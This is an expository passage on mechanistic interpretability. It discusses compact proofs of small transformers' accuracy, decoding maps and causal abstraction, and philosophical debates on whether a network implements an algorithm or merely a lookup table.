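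The bound also depends on how well the explanation fits the network. The table of attention scores is almost a single list of 64 scores, one for each number, repeated for every possible last number. On average, this main pattern is about 620 times stronger than the next one. Networks in which it was more dominant got tighter bounds from proofs of the same length. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, differences in this dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. This is reasonable evidence that the bounds reflect more than the researchers' skill at writing proofs.

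Across all the strategies, however, those that used more understanding tended to give worse bounds. Gross and colleagues explain that a simpler description usually leaves something out, and pessimal ablation assumes the worst case for whatever is missing. Ranking explanations by their bounds without also comparing proof lengths would therefore be a mistake.

The same strategies also work for longer lists. Running the network on every list of twenty numbers would take about 2^148 operations. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

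A random sample would give a better estimate of the accuracy. If a network gets 1,000 random lists right, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of all lists. Gross and colleagues used sampling to estimate that the true accuracy for twenty numbers was about 99.5%. But sampling works just as well on a lookup table, so we can't learn the mechanism from it. For this report, the bound matters mainly as a test of the explanation used to derive it.

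### Neurons as rectangles

The networks that pick the largest number have no MLP layer, which is the hardest part of a transformer to simplify. Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to the MLP layer of networks that add modulo 59 by the pizza method. Earlier researchers had run this layer on every pair of numbers to confirm that it doubles the angle w(a + b)/2. Yip and colleagues count this as no understanding of the layer, because the description is as long as a list of the layer's outputs. The layer has only 65,536 incoming weights, since each of its 512 neurons reads 128 values, but running all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications for those weights alone.

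They found that the layer approximately computes an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase φ, and its outgoing weights form a wave over the possible answers c with a phase of 2φ. If there were a neuron for every φ, their combined output would be

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. (This leaves out the factor that depends on a − b.) The right-hand side is the score that the network needs. With only about a hundred neurons for each frequency, the network approximates the area by thin rectangles, as students do when they first learn about integrals. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. Its phase determines where the rectangle stands, and its weights determine the width.

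This makes it possible to bound the error without running the layer on any pair. The slope of the curve is never more than 2 for any a, b and c, so the curve stays close to the top of a narrow rectangle. Adding up the largest possible error for each rectangle requires only the neurons' phases and widths. The total bounds the error on every input, and computing it takes time proportional to the number of weights.

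For the four frequencies in the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the guaranteed maximum error was between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the real error was only 3% to 5%. They think the real error is smaller because some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, so the errors partly cancel, but they had no computationally efficient way to calculate how much. They also trained 150 more networks, and 100 of the 151 had the expected match between incoming and outgoing frequencies in every neuron. In those 100, the real error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. For these frequencies, the median guaranteed maximum error was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

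This guarantee covers the layer's main waves, not the accuracy of the whole network. An error of half the wave's size could easily exceed the right answer's lead over the other answers, so the bound probably wouldn't certify many sums. The bound does support the account of the layer as an integral, since a bound below 100% would be hard to get if the phases and widths were unrelated to an integral.

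### Comparing rival explanations

Wu and colleagues used proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. For each explanation, they built an idealised network that follows it exactly and calculated the correct answer's lead over the others. They then calculated how far the real network's logits could be from the idealised ones. The real network is proven correct on every input pair where the lead is larger than this difference, and the share of such pairs is a lower bound on its accuracy. A false explanation can't raise this bound above the true accuracy, and gives a low bound because its idealised network is far from the real one.

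In their explanation, the rearrangements shuffle a small set of vectors. This implies that the idealised network has the same lead for all 14,400 pairs, so one run is enough to find it. Grouping the inputs by this symmetry saves work, and the calculation still measures how far the real network departs from the symmetry.

For each of 100 trained networks, the proof based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of only 0%. The proof based on Wu and colleagues' explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. About half the networks had guarantees close to 100%, and most of the others had 0%. The researchers identified the cause of many of the failures. Some networks lacked neurons for some pairs of vectors, and in others a direction that should have been the same for all the neurons in a group varied. Excluding the networks with these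 problems, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Wu and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 0% for cosets, because the neurons do respond to cosets. They had to make many choices to turn the informal explanation into a proof, and some may have been more pessimistic than necessary. A vacuous bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, whereas a tight bound is strong evidence for it.

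Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from the dispute over these networks and ask how to choose between explanations in general. They collect criteria from several traditions in the philosophy of science, including Thomas Kuhn's list of what makes a good theory and David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They compare four approaches to explaining networks and consider compact proofs promising because looking for a tight bound favours accurate explanations and looking for a short calculation favours simple ones. Jaburi also worked on the group networks with Wu, so this assessment isn't independent.

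In their version, an explanation is hard to vary if no small change increases the logarithm of its accuracy minus its complexity. Deleting one answer from the lookup table for addition modulo 113 saves about 6.8 bits, but guessing that answer at random lowers the logarithm of the accuracy by about 6.8 bits, so the difference stays the same. By contrast, deleting the carrying rule from column addition saves only a few bits and makes a large share of the sums wrong.

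Simplicity can also be measured in ways that needn't agree with the time it takes to check a network. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes measuring it by the length of a description of the network's parts and how they fit together, plus the difficulty of interpreting each part. A short description of this kind could still take a long calculation to verify.

### A table with a short proof

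Compact proofs separate algorithms from tables less neatly than the opening comparison suggests, because the lookup-table network for addition modulo 113 also has one. Its non-zero weights and the −1s come to about 51,000 numbers. Someone who knows the design can prove the network perfect by going through these numbers once and confirming that every pair has its own neuron and that the neuron points to the right answer. Running the network on every pair would use the same numbers 12,769 times. By the usual comparison, this is an excellent compact proof, with a tightness of 1, even though the network is certainly a table.

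The proof is short because somebody understands the design, but a table's design can also be easy to understand. A proof about a table, however, needs at least as many steps as the table has entries. A better criterion is therefore whether the check is shorter than the list of answers, or grows more slowly than the list as the domain gets larger.

This stricter criterion adds less to the size criterion than one might hope. A proof normally has to take every weight into account, because a weight left out could have any value. It can therefore be shorter than the list of answers only if the network has fewer weights than the table has entries, and a network that small can rarely hold the table. The usual network for addition modulo 113 has 226,000 weights, so no such proof could take fewer steps than checking all 12,769 entries. The proof for the largest of twenty numbers passes easily, with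 about 2^29 operations for 2^120 lists, but those networks were too small to hold the table.

Compact proofs are more useful than size for deciding which mechanism a network contains, because a tight bound supports a particular explanation and covers every input. Size can show that a network exploits some regularity, but not which one.

### When small errors add up

A bound can also be vacuous when the actual errors are small. In the networks that pick the largest number, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. To save work, Gross and colleagues tried replacing each matrix with its strongest pattern, and each replacement introduced only a small error. But without knowing how the errors combine, they had to assume that the errors reinforced one another in the worst possible way. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guaranteed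 accuracy worthless. Multiplying the matrices first avoids the problem, but the proof was supposed to save that work.

They suspect that in many networks there is no short reason why such errors don't build up. If so, a network could use a well-understood algorithm and still have no compact proof, because the remaining noise has no usable structure. Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest proof either, just as nobody has one for the shortest program. A failure to find a short proof therefore doesn't show that a network is a table.

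The problem gets worse with depth, as more recent work on larger networks shows. Researchers have had to write each proof strategy by hand, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how one could in principle generate proofs automatically. A crosscoder learns to describe a network's activations in many layers at once as a combination of features. The proof goes through the network layer by layer. After each layer, the error is at most the previous error times the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference, plus any error the layer adds. If every layer could triple a difference, ten layers could multiply an early error by about 59,000.

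The researchers tried this on a language model that writes simple stories. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, because the proof handles only the strongest one exactly. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounted for about 30% of the total input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this to 80%, but increased its error in reproducing the activations by 20%. The bounds were still informative only within a single MLP layer and vacuous for the whole model. The paper describes the method as not yet practical for large models, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi had also called scaling an open problem a year earlier. The successful proofs of accuracy described here all concern one-layer networks with an exactly defined task.

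Gross and colleagues had suggested avoiding the worst case by estimating typical behaviour instead of seeking a proof. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for untrained networks with random weights. Its method calculates the expected loss from the weights without running any inputs, and is more efficient than sampling. This may eventually help with errors that have no structure, since the method doesn't assume that they all reinforce one another. Unlike a proof, though, an estimate can be wrong. The result also weakens the link between efficient checking and algorithms, because a network with random weights hasn't learned any task, yet its average behaviour can still be predicted efficiently.

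## Whether internal structure fixes a single answer

Most internal tests described so far require someone to decide what an internal state stands for. An experimenter who swaps the carry in an adding machine must first say which part of the machine holds the carry. The rule for reading internal states as values of variables is called a decoding map. Nothing so far limits this rule, and with enough freedom in choosing it, an observer can describe a lookup table as running almost any algorithm that gives the same answers.

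### Reading a carry into a table

The lookup-table network for two-digit addition has one neuron for each of the 10,000 pairs of numbers. When the input is 17 and 25, only the neuron for that pair fires. An observer who sees it fire knows the input, and can work out that 7 + 5 produces a carry. The observer can then define "the carry" as 1 when the active neuron is one of the 4,500 for pairs whose units digits add up to ten or more, and as 0 otherwise. By this definition, the network has the right carry for every sum just before it answers. The observer can define the units digit and the tens digits in the same way, and then claim that the network adds by columns.

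The interchange test doesn't rule this out, even though swapping neurons between 17 + 25 and 30 + 47 never gives 32, because the observer can redefine the swap too. On real inputs every neuron outputs 0 or 1, so the observer can decide what an output of 0.9 would mean. For example, the observer can say that an output of 0.9 from the neuron for 12 and 20 stands for "17 + 25 without the carry". To remove the carry, the observer switches off the neuron for 17 and 25 and sets the neuron for 12 and 20 to 0.9. The network then answers 32, as a column adder would. Other pairs need other values so that no state stands for two things, but there are enough values between 0 and 1 for all of them.

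This mapping is obviously a cheat, because the observer does the arithmetic and credits it to the network. The observer has to add the units digits to decide which 4,500 neurons count as carrying, and has to know that the answer should be 32 to pick the neuron for 12 and 20. It is harder to say which rule the observer has broken.

### Rocks and walls

Philosophers met this problem in a more extreme form. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. An abstract machine might, for example, alternate between two states for seven minutes, in the order ABABABA. A rock changes slightly all the time, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam would call its physical states during the odd-numbered minutes "A" and those during the even-numbered minutes "B", so that the rock also goes through ABABABA. John Searle claimed at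 about the same time that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules must have the same structure as the program.

The rock has no inputs or outputs. For machines that have them, Putnam concluded that anything with the right inputs and outputs runs every program with those inputs and outputs. If he was right, any table that gives the right sums runs the column method, and no internal criterion can separate the table from the method.

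David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a program also specifies what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Putnam's labels describe only what the rock did in those seven minutes, not what it would have done if it had started in B. Chalmers saw that requiring a system to match the program in those other circumstances was still too weak, because an object with little more than a clock and a dial could do so for any program without inputs. A program's state usually consists of several variables, so he also required that each variable correspond to its own part of the physical system, and that the parts affect one another as the program specifies for every combination of values.

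The requirement about other circumstances doesn't exclude tables, since a complete table would give the right answer for any input. The requirement of separate parts excludes the lookup-table network. Suppose an observer reads the carry from one group of neurons and the sum of the tens digits from another, with no neuron in both. Only one neuron fires at a time. If silence in the carry group means "no carry", then the active neuron must be in that group for every sum with a carry. The tens group is silent for all those sums, so the observer reads the same tens value for 17 + 25 as for 57 + 85, although the correct values are 3 and 13. If silence means "carry", the same problem arises for sums without a carry.

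A table built differently does pass. The machine described earlier, which reads the carry from a table of 10,000 entries and then adds it to the tens, has a separate part for each variable, and each part depends on the input digits as it should. So Chalmers's reply works for rocks, walls and the simplest kind of table, but not for every table.

It is also too strict for most trained networks. In the network that adds modulo 59 by the pizza method, each neuron for a given frequency has its own phase, so it mixes the cosine and sine of the same angle, and the two variables have no separate neurons. Researchers therefore usually read variables from combinations of neurons, which restores some of the freedom that Chalmers took from the observer.

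### Any network, any algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. They write the algorithm as a diagram of variables, each computed from earlier ones. The network implements the algorithm if, under some map from network states to variables, intervening on a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to the same result. A strict version requires separate neurons for each variable, much as Chalmers does. The common version first applies an alignment map, a reversible function that re-expresses each layer's activations in new coordinates, and then requires separate coordinates for each variable. The alignment map is usually linear, which amounts to choosing new axes.

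Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that any network can then be matched to any algorithm for its task, given five assumptions:

- Someone could in principle list the inputs one by one.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For every layer and every answer, some activations of that layer lead to that answer.
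- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof generalises the trick with the neuron at 0.9. Each coordinate is a real number, which can encode the whole input, so the map can put a full copy of the input into every coordinate. The observer can then work out any variable from that variable's coordinate. Swapping a coordinate between two runs usually gives a combination that no input produces. The map sends this combination to activations that the network never uses and that produce the answer the algorithm would give. There are always enough unused activations, because there are uncountably many activations and only countably many inputs.

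The lookup-table network for two-digit addition does not quite meet these assumptions. Adding a carry to 90 + 99 would give 199, an answer that no neuron stores. Ten of the 10,000 sums have this problem, and the observer's claim holds for the rest.

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. In one task, a small network received four short lists of numbers and had to output whether the statements "the first two match" and "the last two match" had the same truth value. With linear maps, interchange accuracy (the share of swaps that change the output as predicted) fell sharply in the network's third layer. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern, which looks like evidence about where the network keeps its variables. With a flexible non-linear map, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. Even a network with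 random weights reached over 80%. For one algorithm, which begins by copying the first list, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. Sutter and colleagues attributed this to the size of their map, because the network's states seemed to contain the first list.

In the language-model experiments, the task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The proposed algorithm works out which of two orders the names appear in and then picks the name accordingly. Of the Pythia models tested, which had 31 to 410 million parameters, only those with at least 160 million learned the task. Yet the non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size while their weights were still random. An untrained model can't be running the algorithm, so the map must have supplied it.

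The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfectly accurate throughout training, even before that point, whereas the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model.

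### Conditions on a valid interpretation

One response is to require more of an interpretation than successful swaps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition with two requirements. First, each value of each variable must correspond to some activations. Second, running the network for one step and then reading the variable must always give the same value as reading the earlier variables and then running one step of the algorithm. Palumbo and colleagues' four conditions, given earlier, are similar, but they also require that replacing part of the network with the explanation's version preserves the output.

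The lookup-table network meets all of these conditions for the column method if the observer may use any map. For 17 + 25, the observer reads a units digit of 2, a carry of 1, and tens digits of 1 and 2, as the column method requires. To replace the network's first step with the column method's, the observer has to turn these values back into a neuron, and the neuron for any pair with the same values will do. For example, the observer can choose the neuron for 13 and 29, and the network still answers 42. The conditions are good at catching wrong readings, but this reading is right for every input. The problem is how much work the observer has to do.

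### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux and colleagues showed that the problem persists for much simpler maps. They trained networks on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, so its table has four entries. Their example network had two hidden layers of three neurons, which made it small enough for them to enumerate its possible explanations.

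They searched for explanations in two ways. First, they deleted parts of the network and kept every remaining piece, or circuit, that still gave the right answers by itself. They found 85 circuits and, on average, 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Second, they started from a candidate algorithm and looked for neurons, or groups of neurons, that behaved like its intermediate values under interchange interventions. Both algorithms they tried fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. The two searches gave 45,702 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, and most of them contradict one another.

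As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to about 3,700 with the algorithm search. The circuit search never found exactly one explanation for a network, and the algorithm search did so for fewer than 2% of networks. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

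XOR is probably close to the worst case for telling a table from an algorithm, because a list of its four answers is about as short as any calculation. One way to build it is (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y), in which the OR gate is on for three of the four inputs. Another is (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), which, like the lookup-table network, has one gate for each input whose answer is 1. If both formulas fitted the same network, we couldn't say whether it was a table.

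On larger tasks, rival explanations can disagree about which algorithm a network uses but agree that it uses one. Researchers dispute whether networks that add modulo a prime use the "clock" algorithm, the "pizza" algorithm or something more general, but in all these explanations the network uses the same few frequencies for every pair of inputs. Internal structure may therefore settle whether a network uses a lookup table even when it doesn't settle which algorithm the network uses.

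### When two programs share an algorithm

Asking which algorithm a system runs assumes that programs fall into groups, one for each algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) traces this view to the computer scientist Robin Milner. The view requires "expresses the same algorithm" to be an equivalence relation, which means that every program must match itself, that if P matches Q then Q must match P, and that if P matches Q and Q matches R then P must match R.

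The chain of tree-reading programs described at the start is a problem for the last requirement, since each program seems to match its neighbour but the two ends don't match. Blass and colleagues give the more everyday example of how Blass alphabetizes exam papers. He splits the pile into small stacks, sorts each stack by inserting papers one at a time, and then merges the stacks in pairs. This is mergesort if each stack holds one paper and insertion sort if there is only one stack, yet changing the stack size by one paper hardly seems to change the algorithm. Even the requirement that a program match itself can cause trouble. On a very simple machine that writes numbers as rows of marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so both versions of Euclid's algorithm can become the same program, which expresses two algorithms if the versions are different.

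Some researchers have looked for something weaker. Noson Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, lists changes that leave a program essentially the same and calls each resulting group of programs an algorithm, without claiming that his list is final. At one extreme, he notes, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm, which would put the table and the column adder together. The 2014 paper considers only programs that turn a fixed number of bits into a fixed number of bits, so the domain is finite, and aims only for relations that capture the intuitive notion "to some degree". *When are two algorithms the same? Towards addressing Hilbert's 24th problem* (2025), whose title repeats Blass and colleagues' question, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance, based on chains of transformations that preserve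 what a program computes. A distance suits gradual chains like the exam papers better, but it might not put tables far from algorithms, because "Run the program on every input and write down the results" is a short instruction that turns any adder for a finite domain into a table.

Seiller's definition does not need groups, because it lets one program implement many algorithms, ordered from less to more detailed. For two-digit addition, the least detailed algorithm is "add the two numbers", which both the table and the column adder implement. Only the column adder should also implement the more detailed algorithm that uses a carry. Whether a system is a table then depends on how detailed the algorithms it implements can be.

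But the answer again depends on the decoding map. Seiller's definition lets any assignment of data to machine states count as a representation. For example, a machine can hold the number 5 as five marks or in binary. The definition also seems to let an observer represent "17, 25 and no carry" by the neuron for 12 and 20 at strength 0.9. Seiller acknowledges that a precise account would include how much computation such representations take, and leaves that account to a later paper.

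### Limiting the decoding map

The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the lookup-table network, the observer can still read the carry by adding up the outputs of the 4,500 carrying neurons, which gives 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there isn't. Any yes-or-no fact about the input can be read with a sum of this kind. But the restriction does make swapping harder. Removing the carry along the direction of this sum subtracts only 1/4,500 from each of the 4,500 neurons, so the neuron for 17 and 25 still outputs 0.9998 and the network still outputs 42. A map that swapped many directions at once might do better.

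The drawback of searching only with linear maps is that networks may not store information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite several studies in which they apparently don't. If a linear search fails, the variable may be missing, or the network may hold it in another form. This doubt applies to Mueller and colleagues' search for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, which was linear and succeeded on 65% of pairs.

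Another remedy is to fit the map on some inputs and test it on others. This works well against the plain table. A map fitted to half of the 10,000 neurons contains nothing about the rest, and guessing "no carry" for those is right only about 55% of the time. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed too. But their perfect scores on random language models also came from sentences not used in fitting, though these shared names with the ones that were. So the result depends on how different the test inputs are, and there is no rule for how different they should be. A map that generalises may also have learned the task itself. If the digits of both numbers can still be recovered from a random network's states, a flexible map can learn column addition from some sums and apply it to the others.

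The third option, counting the map as part of the explanation, is the most promising for telling tables from algorithms. To read the carry from the lookup-table network, the observer needs one bit per neuron, or 10,000 bits. To make the swaps work, the observer also has to choose a state with the right answer for each pair with its carry changed. With about 200 possible answers, this takes roughly 76,000 more bits. Listing the network's answers takes only about 76,000 bits in total, so "it is a table" is the shorter explanation. An observer who knows which pair each neuron belongs to could replace the long map with a short rule, but that rule would be column addition, so the explanation would contain the method twice. In a real column adder, the map only has to point to the wire that holds the carry.

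This still leaves open how much extra length a gain in accuracy is worth. Researchers who use probes have argued about the same trade-off for years. They have tried limiting how much a probe can memorise, plotting accuracy against complexity, and measuring total description length, but according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled it. Length also depends on the language of the description. The choice of language hardly matters for two-digit addition, where the gap is tens of thousands of bits, but it could change the result for XOR. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks, and they ask whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

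They also consider giving up on a single explanation and asking only that an explanation help predict and control the network. The claim that the table contains a carry does badly even by this standard. It predicts the result of every swap the observer has defined, but only because the observer defined the swaps to make it do so. It doesn't help predict what happens when a part breaks, which anyone can observe without a decoding map. If the part that holds the carry in a column adder sticks at 0, 4,500 sums go wrong, whereas a broken neuron in the lookup-table network spoils only one.
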